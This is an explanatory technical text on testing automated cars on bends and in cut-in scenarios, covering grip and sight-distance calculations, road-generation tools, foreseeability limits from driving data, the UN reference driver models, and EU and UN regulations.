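The lateral acceleration on a bend with a 500 m radius is 2.6 m/s² at 130 km/h and 1.5 m/s² at 100 km/h. Apart from a small contribution from the road's banking, it comes from the tyres, which can supply at most μ × g, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². The maximum speed on a flat bend of radius R is therefore √(μ × g × R). With a friction coefficient of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, that is 71 km/h at a radius of 50 m and 225 km/h at 500 m. Some simulated drivers plan their speed with this formula, including Driver.AI, one of two systems tested in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021).

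Road designers stay far below the limit, so that a bend remains comfortable and leaves grip in reserve. They choose the smallest radius from

R = speed² / (g × (f + e))

where f is the share of friction they allow for turning and e is the banking. With f = 0.10 and e = 0.06, plausible values for a fast road, a bend for 130 km/h needs a radius of about 830 m, while a 500 m bend suits about 100 km/h. The running example therefore fits a 500 m bend well, but 130 km/h there is faster than a designer would plan for.

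### Braking in a bend

Tyres have a limited amount of grip, which turning and braking have to share. If grip is equal in all directions, a common simplification, the braking that remains is

available braking = √((μ × g)² − (speed² / R)²)

On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at 3.9 m/s² on a straight, but a bend with a 500 m radius reduces this by 25% to 2.9 m/s² at 130 km/h. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the same bend reduces it by only 6%, from 7.8 to 7.4 m/s².

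The loss shrinks as the car slows down because turning then needs less grip. With this included, an emergency stop from 130 km/h takes 182 m on the wet bend and 166 m on a wet straight. A tester who assumed 2.9 m/s² throughout the stop would calculate 222 m and overestimate the effect of the bend.

The next table shows the same calculation for the running example, in which the automated car brakes 0.35 s after lane intrusion, as hard as the wet road allows. The actual gap is 15 m.

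| Radius | Lateral acceleration at 100 km/h | Braking available at first | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 3.9 m/s² | 11.8 m |
| 1,000 m | 0.8 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² | 11.9 m |
| 500 m | 1.5 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 12.3 m |
| 250 m | 3.1 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 14.7 m |

Gentle bends have little effect on the gap needed, but the effect grows quickly as the radius shrinks. Halving the radius from 1,000 to 500 m adds 0.4 m to the gap, and halving it again adds 2.4 m, which uses up almost all the room in the example. However, a car at 100 km/h on the 250 m bend already needs 79% of the available grip just to turn. A careful system would have slowed down before the bend, which would have changed the cut-in scenario.

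### Sight distance

On the inside of a bend, a barrier, hedge or tunnel wall can block the view. The distance a car can see along its lane is approximately

sight distance = √(8 × R × clearance)

where the clearance is the sideways distance from the car's path to the obstruction. With a radius of 500 m and a clearance of 5 m, it is 141 m. A car at 130 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.75 s needs 157 m to stop, so it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 46 km/h. Even with a delay of 0.35 s it would need 143 m. To stop in time, the car with the longer delay must drive no faster than 122 km/h, or the bend must have a radius of at least 620 m.

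Clearance depends on the lane. Where traffic drives on the right, the fast lane of a left-hand bend runs close to the central barrier. If the clearance there is 3 m on a bend of 500 m radius, the sight distance falls to 110 m and the highest safe speed to 106 km/h. How far a sensor can see may also depend on whether it sits above the top of the barrier. Two tests on bends of the same radius can therefore differ greatly in sight distance.

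### Which lane the other car is in

The formula for the car that misses a bend also gives the sideways offset of a vehicle ahead. A vehicle at distance d in the same lane is d² / (2R) to the side of the point straight ahead. On a bend of 500 m radius, a car 60 m away is offset by 3.6 m, which is one lane width. A system that assumed a straight road would place this car in the next lane and might not brake for it. It might also brake for a car in the lane on the outside of the bend, because that car would be straight ahead.

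Systems therefore estimate the curvature from lane markings, a map or the vehicle's yaw rate, but small errors matter at long range. If a system estimates the radius of a 500 m bend as 625 m, it misplaces a car 100 m ahead by 2 m, more than half a lane width. At the start of a clothoid, the vehicle is barely turning, so a system that relies on yaw rate predicts a straight road. At the far end of the 100 m clothoid described earlier, this prediction is off by 3.3 m.

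A bend can also make a car that is keeping to its lane appear to cut in. In the example, the gap shrinks from 25 to 15 m during the drift. On a bend with a 500 m radius, the sideways offset caused by the curve falls from 0.6 to 0.2 m over the same period. A car in the middle of the lane on the inside of the bend therefore appears to move 0.4 m towards the automated car, slightly more than the 0.375 m that counts as normal wandering for the reference driver in the United Nations regulation. To avoid mistaking this for a cut-in, a system has to measure the movement against the lane markings.

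A car at distance d ahead on a bend of radius R is at an angle of d / (2R) radians from straight ahead of the sensor. This angle is 5.7° for a car 100 m ahead on a bend with a radius of 500 m. On a slip road with a radius of 100 m, a sensor that covers only 10° to either side would not detect a car more than 35 m ahead.

Experiments that vary the radius and measure these errors are hard to find. In *Critical scenario identification for realistic testing of autonomous driving systems*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2022) use a simulated bend to illustrate a Volvo function for driving in queues. The car detects a slower one in its lane and gradually reduces speed. They treat road layout as one of two groups of parameters, but describe only the other group, the vehicles, in detail. The example does not show how much the radius matters.

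### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

Although curvature is optional in Annex 3 of the United Nations regulation, the track tests in Annex 5 require some driving on bends:

- The system must stay in its lane across its speed range and at different curvatures.
- It must stop for an obstacle on a curved section of road.
- It must follow another vehicle on straight and curved sections, including when that vehicle brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more.

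None of these tests has a fixed curve radius. The manufacturer declares the limits within which its system works, and the authority chooses combinations of speed, curvature and other parameters inside them. The minimum list for cut-ins covers TTC, distance, speeds and lateral motion, but not bends. An authority can add them, but a system could pass the minimum programme without being tested on the running example in a curve. The test surface must provide the grip the scenario requires, so a programme can easily leave out wet bends, where turning and braking compete most for grip.

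Other paragraphs of the regulation affect bends indirectly. The system must adapt its speed to narrow radii, though the regulation gives no figure. A system approved for 130 km/h needs a forward detection range of at least 150 m, but on the bend with a 500 m radius and 5 m of clearance, a sensor with that range can detect objects only up to 141 m ahead. The regulation covers this case with a general requirement that the system limit its maximum speed to suit its actual detection range.

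Under the regulation, the system should also aim for no more than 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration when it changes lane or moves partly into the next lane to pass an obstacle. With the smooth motion profile described in the previous section, moving 3.6 m then takes at least 4.8 s. The limit excludes the acceleration due to the bend, so on a bend of 500 m radius at 130 km/h the total can reach 3.6 m/s², or 92% of the grip on the wet road. This maximum is the same for a lane change in either direction, because the car accelerates first to one side and then to the other, and one of the two adds to the acceleration from the bend.

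### Generating roads that make a car leave its lane

Regulators leave the choice of bends to the authority, while software-testing researchers use programs to search for difficult ones. The researchers simulate a single car on an empty road and count a failure, called "out of bounds", when it leaves its lane. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* describes an early tool, AsFault, which used a genetic algorithm to alter roads repeatedly until the car failed.

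To alter a road, a program needs a numerical description of it. Many tools use a list of points and draw a smooth line through them. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes DeepJanus, which uses splines, and *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (2021) uses Bezier curves. Other tools describe the road as a sequence of curvature values. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) uses five such values to define a road in the format of the 2022 and 2023 tool competitions. Curvature values give direct control over how sharply each part bends, but the resulting road can loop back and cross itself.

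Frenetic, an entry in the 2021 competition, used curvature values. Its 2022 successor, FreneticV, produced fewer roads that cross themselves. AmbieGen, also from 2022, searches for varied roads that make the car fail. *Modelling and Search-Based Testing of Robot Controllers Using Enzymatic Numerical P Systems* (2023) scales its roads down for E-puck, a small wheeled robot.

Finding a failing road is easy. The Bezier-curve method found at least one in every trial and with every setting, so failure rates are more informative. The largest set of results comes from SensoDat, a collection of roads generated by Frenetic, FreneticV and AmbieGen that researchers had already run in the simulator BeamNG.tech. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) used 32,580 of these roads in a contest where five tools had to pick the roads on which the car had failed, without seeing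 the results, rather than generate new roads.

| Selection method | Average share of selected roads on which the car failed |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 38% |
| DETOUR | 47% |
| CertiFail | 52% |
| Graph Selector | 54% |
| DRVN Tool | 74% |
| ITS4SDC | 80% |

ITS4SDC also needed 58% less simulation time per failure than random selection. The roads it selected had a mean curvature of 0.036, compared with 0.039 for the random ones. Average curvature is therefore a weak predictor of whether the car will fail. The order and spacing of the bends probably matter more, so *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) predicts failures by processing the road as a sequence.

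The 38% failure rate is uncertain. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, drew a sample of 6,122 roads from the same collection, half of them failures, and report that it includes every failure in the collection. That implies about 3,061 failures in more than 32,000 roads, or under 10%. Different weighting of the 36 groups of roads cannot explain the gap, since even the group with the lowest failure rate in the random selection had 22%. A stricter definition of leaving the lane might explain it.

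The same study correlated 200 features of each run with its outcome. Road length had the strongest correlation, at −0.71, so shorter roads failed more often. Failing roads also had fewer left turns (−0.59) and less variation in their turn angles (−0.42). None of the 16 features with a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction measures a bend's radius. These correlations partly reflect how the three generators build roads, so they may not hold for roads from other generators. The best predictions of a run's outcome combined road features with measurements of the car's behaviour, which are available only once the run is under way.

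In these behavioural measurements, failures were associated with larger steering inputs and more variable activity of the electronic stability control, which intervenes when a car begins to slide. This suggests that the failures were related to lateral acceleration and grip. Sight distance and lane assignment are very unlikely to have contributed, because the road was empty and the simulator's own driver, BeamNG.AI, steered the car. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022) reports that BeamNG.AI has the exact road geometry in advance and plans the fastest path it can within set speed limits. The same study describes Dave2, a neural network that steers from camera images and must first detect the bend. The SensoDat failure counts therefore apply to a driver that cannot misjudge the shape of the road, and a camera-based system could fail on quite different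 bends.

### How realistic the generated roads are

The most common objection to these experiments is that nobody would build such roads. The rules for a valid road are mostly geometric. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), for example, the road must start and end at different points, fit into a square measuring 250 by 250, and not intersect itself. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) describes a tool, Deeper, that also forbids turns so sharp that the car has to enter the opposite lane. These rules don't tie the radius to the speed or require a transition curve.

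Birchler and colleagues report a mean curvature of 0.039 for the contest's roads but do not give the unit. If it is per metre, the mean corresponds to a radius of about 25 m, far sharper than a motorway bend and roughly 20 times as sharp as the 500 m bend. A car on dry asphalt could not take such a bend at more than about 50 km/h. A failure there may mean only that the driver was going too fast, which is useful for assessing speed planning but of little use for assessing a system that works only on motorways.

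Participants who watched such tests in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) disagreed about their realism. One thought the roads and obstacles "pretty realistic", while another compared the empty surroundings to a test route for the car industry. These comments concern the look of the scene as much as the shape of the bends, so they are weak evidence of whether the bends are realistic.

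Newer generators are designed to produce more varied or more plausible roads. *RoadGen* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) connects eight types of road component, each with its own parameters, into larger layouts. *DiffRoad* (2024) describes a generator that creates intersections, roundabouts and flyovers, and reports test drives on them in two simulators. With either generator, testers still need to check each bend against the speed at which the car will meet it. They can do this by calculating the lateral acceleration and comparing it with what the road surface allows.

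### Speed and curvature in real traffic

On real roads, sharp bends and high speeds seldom occur together. Han and colleagues calculated the curvature of bends from speed and yaw rate in recordings of Hyundai customers and found that median curvature generally fell as approach speed rose. The upper end of the range followed the same trend, which they attribute to safe road design. Drivers slowed down more for sharper bends. For bends of the same curvature, those who approached faster also drove through faster. Drivers of larger cars were more cautious.

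The way Han and colleagues selected their data exaggerates how much curvature falls with speed. They included only events in which the driver braked and the yaw rate exceeded 5° per second. At 10 m/s, a car reaches that rate only on bends with a radius below 115 m, but at 30 m/s a radius below 344 m is enough. The threshold therefore excludes more gentle bends at low speeds, which creates such a trend by itself. It would also exclude the 500 m bend, where a car at 130 km/h turns at only 4.1° per second. The data describe junctions and sharp corners better than motorway bends. The upper end of the curvature range is better evidence, because the threshold removes only the gentlest bends.

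Speed and radius cannot be chosen independently, because some combinations are physically impossible. Suppose a tester draws speeds evenly from 60 to 130 km/h and radii evenly from 50 to 1,000 m. On dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8, no car could hold its speed round the bend in about 5% of the tests. If the tester instead draws curvature evenly from 0.001 to 0.02 per metre, which covers the same radii, the share rises to 40%, because most of that range is tight bends. Many of the remaining tests would still be far more severe than anything drivers choose.

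Testers can avoid this by specifying the speed and lateral acceleration and calculating the radius as speed² divided by lateral acceleration. For a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s², the radius is 139 m at 60 km/h and 652 m at 130 km/h. The tester then directly controls how much grip the bend requires, although sight distance and the position of the car ahead still change with the radius.

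## Setting the limits of each parameter

Testers usually limit each parameter to values that make a scenario both foreseeable and preventable. A scenario is foreseeable if it is likely enough in real traffic to be expected, and preventable if a competent and careful driver could avoid the collision. For an automated car at 100 km/h, a car that cuts in 15 m ahead at 70 km/h is a reasonable test, but one that cuts in 1 m ahead at 10 km/h is not, because hardly anyone drives like that and no system could avoid the crash.

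The phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" appears in a UN framework document of 2019, and the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping later made it a legal duty. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) treats the two conditions as independent, which gives four kinds of event with different consequences:

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
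|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The system must avoid the collision | The system should reduce the harm |
| **Not foreseeable** | Developers collect the event and improve the system | Society covers the loss, for example through insurance |

The Japanese carmakers evaluate only scenarios in which a collision is foreseeable and preventable. The UN regulation's tests also include unavoidable collisions. The regulation sets no numerical limits for "foreseeable" or "preventable", so researchers have tried to supply them.

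### How rare an event can be and still count as foreseeable

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, define foreseeability by a rate. The tester decides how many events per hour of driving may fall outside the range, then chooses the range to match:

events per hour × (1 − share of events inside the range) = accepted rate

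The data came from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove a 50 km route six times, for a total of 63 hours on urban roads, rural roads and motorways. The recordings contain 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 per hour. If the tester accepts one cut-in outside the range every ten hours of driving, the range has to contain 1 − 0.1 / 4.71 = 97.9% of all cut-ins.

Finding that range requires a probability distribution, which de Gelder and Op den Camp estimated in two ways. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every recorded event and adds the curves up. It assumes no particular overall shape and keeps any relationship between the parameters. The other method, from extreme value theory, treats one parameter at a time and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to only its most extreme values, a choice of curve that the theory justifies.

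A braking car ahead illustrates the second method. The recordings contain 20.6 such events per hour, and the mean deceleration exceeds 1.18 m/s² in 10% of them, or 2.06 per hour. To leave only 0.1 events per hour outside the range, the limit has to exclude the top 4.9% of these 2.06 events. On the fitted curve, that limit is 2.34 m/s². The next table compares the limits from the two methods.

| Parameter | Method | One event outside the range per 10 hours | One per 100 hours |
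|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in: shortest gap | Kernel density | 3.1 m | 0.9 m |
| Cut-in: other car's speed as a share of the automated car's | Kernel density | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| | Extreme values | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Braking car ahead: highest mean deceleration | Kernel density | 3.0 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| | Extreme values | 2.3 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |
| Slower car ahead: its speed as a share of the automated car's | Kernel density | 0.50 | 0.13 |
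| | Extreme values | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The kernel density limits are wider partly because they have to hold for several parameters together. They are only one of many sets of limits that satisfy the equation. In the running example, the other car drives at 0.70 times the automated car's speed. At one event per ten hours, this cut-in is exactly on the limit by one method and outside it by the other.

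The accepted rate matters even more than the method. At one event per 100 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet 100 events daily. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose their rates for illustration and expect a large deployment to need much lower ones. Lower rates need more data. Even one event per 100 hours requires roughly 100 hours of recording, so 63 hours are too few. At that rate the kernel density limits lie beyond the most extreme recorded events, where they depend on the shape of the bell curve, for which de Gelder and Op den Camp give no reason other than convenience.

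The braking limits also show that 63 hours of driving can miss the hardest braking. The highest limit, 5.4 m/s², is below the 6 m/s² at which the car ahead must brake in the UN regulation's track tests. These are limits on mean deceleration, so the peaks were higher, but any driver would expect the car ahead to make an emergency stop at some point. The drivers also covered a single route, in daylight and good weather, so the limits apply only to systems that drive in similar conditions.

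*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger collection, combining about 34.5 million miles of recorded driving by more than 3,500 Americans with ten years of national crash records. At an average of 30 mph, the recordings cover over a million hours, enough by the same rule of thumb for a rate of one event per million hours. They include about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. Police reports cover the worst crashes but contain no continuous record of speed and position, so Ali and colleagues look for matching events in the recordings to supply that data.

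Turns at junctions, the example used to demonstrate the approach, account for 27.3% of vehicles in non-fatal crashes reported to the police, but only 13.3% of those in fatal crashes and 12.7% of recorded near-crashes. A tester who used only one of these sources would therefore misjudge how much attention the scenario deserves.

### Combinations that nobody drives

Another method sets each parameter's limits separately. *Defining Reasonably Foreseeable Parameter Ranges Using Real-World Traffic Data* (Nakamura, Muslim et al., 2022) fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between a fixed minimum and maximum, to each parameter and keeps the range that holds, for example, 99% of the probability. *Cut-Out Scenario Generation With Reasonability Foreseeable Parameter Range From Real Highway Dataset* (Muslim, Endo et al., 2023) applies the idea to cut-outs. *Logical Scenarios Parameterization for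 Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zlocki, Konig et al., 2022) compares cut-ins and braking on Japanese and German motorways.

According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, this method assumes that the parameters are independent. An example shows why that is risky. Suppose that 1% of cut-ins have a gap below 5 m and 1% have a closing speed above 60 km/h. If gap and closing speed were independent, one cut-in in 10,000 would have both, giving a TTC of at most 0.3 s. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, a driver would meet such a cut-in about every 2,100 hours.

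Han and colleagues found that drivers leave longer gaps when the closing speed is higher. If the two values followed a joint normal distribution (after suitable rescaling) with an assumed correlation of 0.6, only about one cut-in in 140 million would reach both limits, or one every 30 million hours. Even a weaker correlation would make the combination much rarer than the separate limits imply.

A rectangular parameter range can include combinations of values for which there are no events, even if the tester derives it from the joint distribution. The kernel density limits for one event per 100 hours allow speeds up to 180 km/h for the automated car, a speed ratio down to 0.10 and a gap down to 0.9 m. These limits therefore allow a car doing 18 km/h to cut in 0.9 m ahead of one doing 180 km/h, which leaves a TTC of 0.02 s. Such combinations remain because the equation only limits how many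 events fall outside the range.

A tester could instead draw the limit along a line of equal probability density, so that it follows the recorded events and leaves out the corners. The limits would no longer fit in a table of minimums and maximums, and the shortest gap in the test programme would depend on the speeds. De Gelder and Op den Camp prefer to avoid assumptions that they cannot justify, but concede that there is no objective truth against which to judge which set of limits is better.

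### The first reference driver

Judging the second condition, preventability, requires a driver to compare the system with. Annex 3 of the UN regulation provides two simulated drivers as guidance, performance models 1 and 2.

Model 1 is the reference driver from the calculations on manoeuvre duration, an attentive human in a car with driver assistance, who can only brake. This driver starts to brake 1.15 s after the other car drifts more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, provided the TTC is below 2 s. The delay consists of 0.4 s to evaluate the risk and 0.75 s to start braking. Braking then builds up to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², within 0.6 s. Once the two cars fully overlap sideways, the maximum rises to 0.85 g. These braking values assume a road with excellent grip.

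For the running example, with a lateral speed of 1 m/s, these values give the following sequence:

| Time since the drift began | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The other car starts to drift | 25.0 m |
| 0.38 s | The drift exceeds 0.375 m | 21.9 m |
| 0.78 s | The driver has evaluated the risk | 18.5 m |
| 1.20 s | Lane intrusion | 15.0 m |
| 1.53 s | The driver starts to brake | 12.3 m |
| 2.13 s | The brakes reach 0.774 g | 7.7 m |
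| 2.92 s | The two speeds are equal | 5.3 m |

The TTC is about 1.5 s when the driver starts to brake, so the 2 s condition does not delay the braking. The collision is preventable, with 5.3 m to spare.

Annex 3 states that this driver, following at a headway of 2 s, can cope with a car ahead braking at up to 1 g. The accompanying guidance on test difficulty therefore lists no difficult or unavoidable cases for this scenario. The result depends heavily on the assumed headway, and many drivers follow more closely.

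### The second reference driver

Model 2 is the fuzzy-logic driver model that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had recommended. It has no fixed TTC threshold and brakes harder as the danger grows. It first checks for a lateral risk, which exists if the other car would close the sideways gap before the automated car had passed it, with an allowance of 0.1 s. In the example, the other car needs 1.8 s to close the 1.8 m sideways gap, while the automated car would need 4.1 s to pass it if both cars are 4.5 m long. The model therefore detects a risk as soon as the drift begins.

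Two measures then grade how unsafe the gap is. The proactive measure, PFS, concerns what would happen if the other car braked hard, and the critical measure, CFS, concerns the collision that follows if the other car keeps its speed. Each rises linearly from 0 at its safe distance to 1 at its unsafe distance.

The distances depend on a reaction time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the automated car, and maximum braking of 7 m/s² for the other. If v is the automated car's speed, V the other car's speed and Δv the difference, the proactive distances are

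PFS safe distance = v × 0.75 s + v² / (2 × 4 m/s²) − V² / (2 × 7 m/s²) + 2 m

PFS unsafe distance = v × 0.75 s + v² / (2 × 6 m/s²) − V² / (2 × 7 m/s²)

The model subtracts 2 m from the gap before comparing it with them. If the automated car is not yet braking or accelerating, the critical distances are

CFS safe distance = Δv × 0.75 s + Δv² / (2 × 4 m/s²)

CFS unsafe distance = Δv × 0.75 s + Δv² / (2 × 6 m/s²)

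The driver's braking follows from the two values:

- If CFS is above 0, braking = 4 m/s² + CFS × 2 m/s².
- If CFS is 0, braking = PFS × 4 m/s².

At speeds of 100 and 70 km/h, PFS rises from 0 at a gap of 92.3 m to 1 at 58.1 m, and CFS rises from 0 at 14.9 m to 1 at 12.0 m. With a gap of 15 m, PFS is 1 and CFS is 0, so the driver brakes at 4 m/s². With a gap of 14 m, CFS is (14.9 − 14) / (14.9 − 12.0), or about 0.32, and the driver brakes at about 4.6 m/s². At 12 m or less, the driver brakes at the maximum of 6 m/s².

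Braking begins after the reaction time and builds up at 12.65 m/s³, the same rate as in model 1. Because the lateral check detects the risk at the start of the drift, the driver in the example starts to brake after 0.75 s, with 18.8 m left. The speeds are equal when the gap is 8.8 m, compared with 5.3 m for model 1, although model 2 brakes about half as hard.

Model 2 is sometimes more cautious than a human driver. If the other car cuts in 55 m ahead instead of 15 m, the TTC is 6.6 s, and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² after the reaction time would prevent a collision. Most people would lift their foot off the accelerator. PFS is still 1 at that distance, so the model brakes at 4 m/s², enough to alarm the passengers and the driver behind. This is harmless when the model is used only to decide whether a collision is preventable, but it makes the model a poor example of everyday driving.

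### Difficulty bands

Annex 5 uses each model to sort tests by difficulty, and the approval authority may use either method. Model 1 gives the three bands already described, with limits at 5 and 7.6 m/s² in all three scenarios. The model 2 bands have lower thresholds for cut-outs and braking than for cut-ins.

| Model 2 band | Cut-in | Cut-out or braking car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | PFS up to 0.85 | PFS = 0 |
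| Medium | PFS above 0.85, CFS below 0.9 | PFS above 0, CFS below 0.5 |
| Difficult | CFS of 0.9 or more | CFS of 0.5 or more |
| Unavoidable | The model collides | The model collides |

The running example is "avoidable" by the first method, since the model 1 driver needs about 3.1 m/s² with the build-up included. By the second method it is "medium", whether the tester measures the gap at the start of the drift or at lane intrusion.

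The bands can be narrow. At the speeds in the example, and allowing for the time brakes take to build up force, a cut-in is avoidable under model 1 if the drift begins at a gap of more than about 21.3 m and unavoidable below about 19.7 m. An authority that wants a difficult test has to set the gap within this 1.6 m range. If it varies the gap in steps of 5 m, it may miss the range entirely.

### How far the reference drivers disagree

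The result in this example also depends heavily on the choice of driver model. Model 1 avoids the collision if the drift begins at a gap of at least 19.7 m. Model 2 needs only about 14 m, because it reacts to the drift from the start. The cut-in rule in paragraph 5.2.5.2 requires 8.7 m at lane intrusion, which corresponds to 18.7 m at the start of the drift. If the drift begins at 17 m, the collision is unpreventable under model 1, preventable under model 2 and outside the scope of the cut-in rule.

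In simulations by Alms and colleagues, the models ranked in the same order over many combinations of speed, gap and lateral speed. Model 1 crashed in about a quarter of the runs. Model 2 crashed in 5.6% at low speeds and 11.5% at high speeds. SUMO's own driver model crashed least often, in 3.3% and 9.9%, but it recognises a lane change the moment it starts, which no human or sensor can do. In the 2024 comparison by de Gelder and Op den Camp, model 1 crashed more often than the cut-in rule in cut-ins but less often in the other two scenarios, so neither model 1 nor the rule is consistently stricter.

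De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) model the driver differently, using a standard car-following model with a reaction time that varies at random around a mean of 0.92 s and a maximum braking of 6 m/s². The same concrete scenario can therefore end in a collision in one run and not in the next. They call a collision preventable if the simulated driver avoids it in at least half of the runs, and repeat each scenario between seven and 100 times until the result is clear enough. For example, if a car ahead loses 85% of its speed at a mean deceleration of 5 m/s², the collision is preventable at initial speeds of 10 and 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s or more.

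De Gelder and Op den Camp also estimated how often this driver would crash in ordinary cut-ins by simulating 10,000 drawn from the recorded distribution. The driver crashed in 24 of them, and a more efficient sampling method gave a probability of 0.206% per cut-in. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, that means one collision about every 103 hours. No skilled and attentive driver crashes that often, so the benchmark is far too lenient. This is probably because the simulated car appears in the lane at once, without a visible drift, and the smoothed distribution may contain shorter gaps than drivers really leave. De Gelder and Op den Camp call for evidence that the driver model is realistic before anyone uses it to judge a system.

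*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the company's system with NIEON, a reference driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo also adds scenarios that its cars have never met but that it considers foreseeable, which limits based purely on recorded frequency would leave out. However, Waymo chose the benchmark for its own system and has an interest in the result.

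### Whether a human is the right yardstick

The main argument for using a human driver as the reference is public acceptance. People know roughly what a careful driver can do, and would find it hard to forgive a machine for a crash that such a driver would have avoided. According to UN News, the 2026 UN rules use the same standard, requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver.

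One objection is that the standard is too lenient. In Model 1, the human driver brakes 1.15 s after noticing the drift, while paragraph 5.2.5.2 allows an automated system 0.35 s. A system that waited as long as the human would lose its main advantage, which is reacting faster.

The regulation partly addresses this objection. Immediately after the duty on foreseeable and preventable collisions, it requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. Read literally, this makes human performance the minimum standard, so if a system could have avoided a crash, the manufacturer cannot excuse it by pointing out that a person would have crashed too. However, this requirement is hard to enforce because an authority would have to know what the system could do.

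The opposite objection is that the standard is too strict. If a system must avoid every collision that a human could, a single weakness could keep it off the road even if it crashed far less often overall than human drivers. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that this delay could lead to deaths. Comparing the collision probability over a whole type of scenario removes this problem, but it would allow a system to fail in situations that people handle easily. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether the public would accept that. According to them, Waymo had already proposed combining the two approaches by comparing performance in individual scenarios and setting a threshold for each type.

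Both objections assume that testers know what a competent and careful human would do. Crash records are of limited use, because investigators often cannot establish whether a driver was paying attention, especially when the driver died. The reference drivers also cover only the last few seconds. The Japanese carmakers exclude earlier stages, such as following a lorry whose load looks likely to fall, from common tests because they think carmakers should compete on anticipation. A careful driver would change lane or drop back long before the load fell, but no model in Annex 3 does this.

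When setting the limits of a test range, a human reference is more useful as a minimum than as a maximum. It identifies inexcusable collisions, but testers who stop at the human limit will not find out how much better the system could do.

### What EU law fixes

Laws differ in how many of these limits they set directly. UN Regulation No. 157 sets several, including the time-to-collision (TTC) formula for cut-ins. It also requires an automated car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h, if the expected point of impact is within 0.2 m of the car's centreline. Above 60 km/h, it only requires strategies to reduce the risk.

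EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a defined area. Part 1 of Annex III sets out the parameters for manufacturers and authorities to use in traffic scenarios. The EU regulation uses "reasonably foreseeable" differently from the UN regulation. In the EU text, the phrase describes nominal scenarios, the non-critical encounters of normal driving, while critical scenarios include unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". Under the UN regulation, a cut-in can be both foreseeable and critical, so a tester who applied the EU meaning in a UN test programme would leave out critical events.

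The EU regulation measures the overall result against comparable human-driven transport and gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that this value is only an example. The manufacturer defines the criteria and has to justify how they follow from the data. It may use other measures, such as deaths per kilometre or per trip.

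Such a target could also determine how rare an event has to be before testers may ignore it. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the events outside the tested range killed someone. If one such event occurred every 100 hours, there would be 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, 100 times the indicative value. To meet that value, the range would have to leave out only one event per 10,000 hours, and estimating that range would take about 10,000 hours of recordings. The rates in de Gelder and Op den Camp's case study are therefore far from what such a target would require.

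In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The annex caps the speed at 30 km/h. It drops the usual conditions for critical scenarios and requires the system to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path in the direction of travel.

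That duty makes a reference driver unnecessary. The manufacturer has to choose a speed at which the car can avoid every foreseeable obstacle, rather than argue about which collisions were preventable. For example, if a child can step out 2 m ahead, a car with a delay of 0.35 s and braking of 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 12 km/h or less.

The annex lists eight positions for the "smallest relevant object", for example within 1 m of the point where a downward ramp reaches a constant slope. For a moving object, it states only that the crossing should result in "a high risk of collision", and gives no speed, distance or TTC. The manufacturer specifies the smallest object and the safety distance, and the authority sets the criteria for passing. Two authorities could therefore test the same eight positions but use quite different crossings.

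### What the 2026 UN rules leave to the manufacturer

The global rules adopted on 24 June 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, move further away from fixed values. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The explanation is in the session report reproduced with *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations.

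The parallel proposal, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, as well as monitoring after release. The vehicles it covers range from small shuttles to buses and lorries, and no single cut-in formula could suit them all in every kind of traffic.

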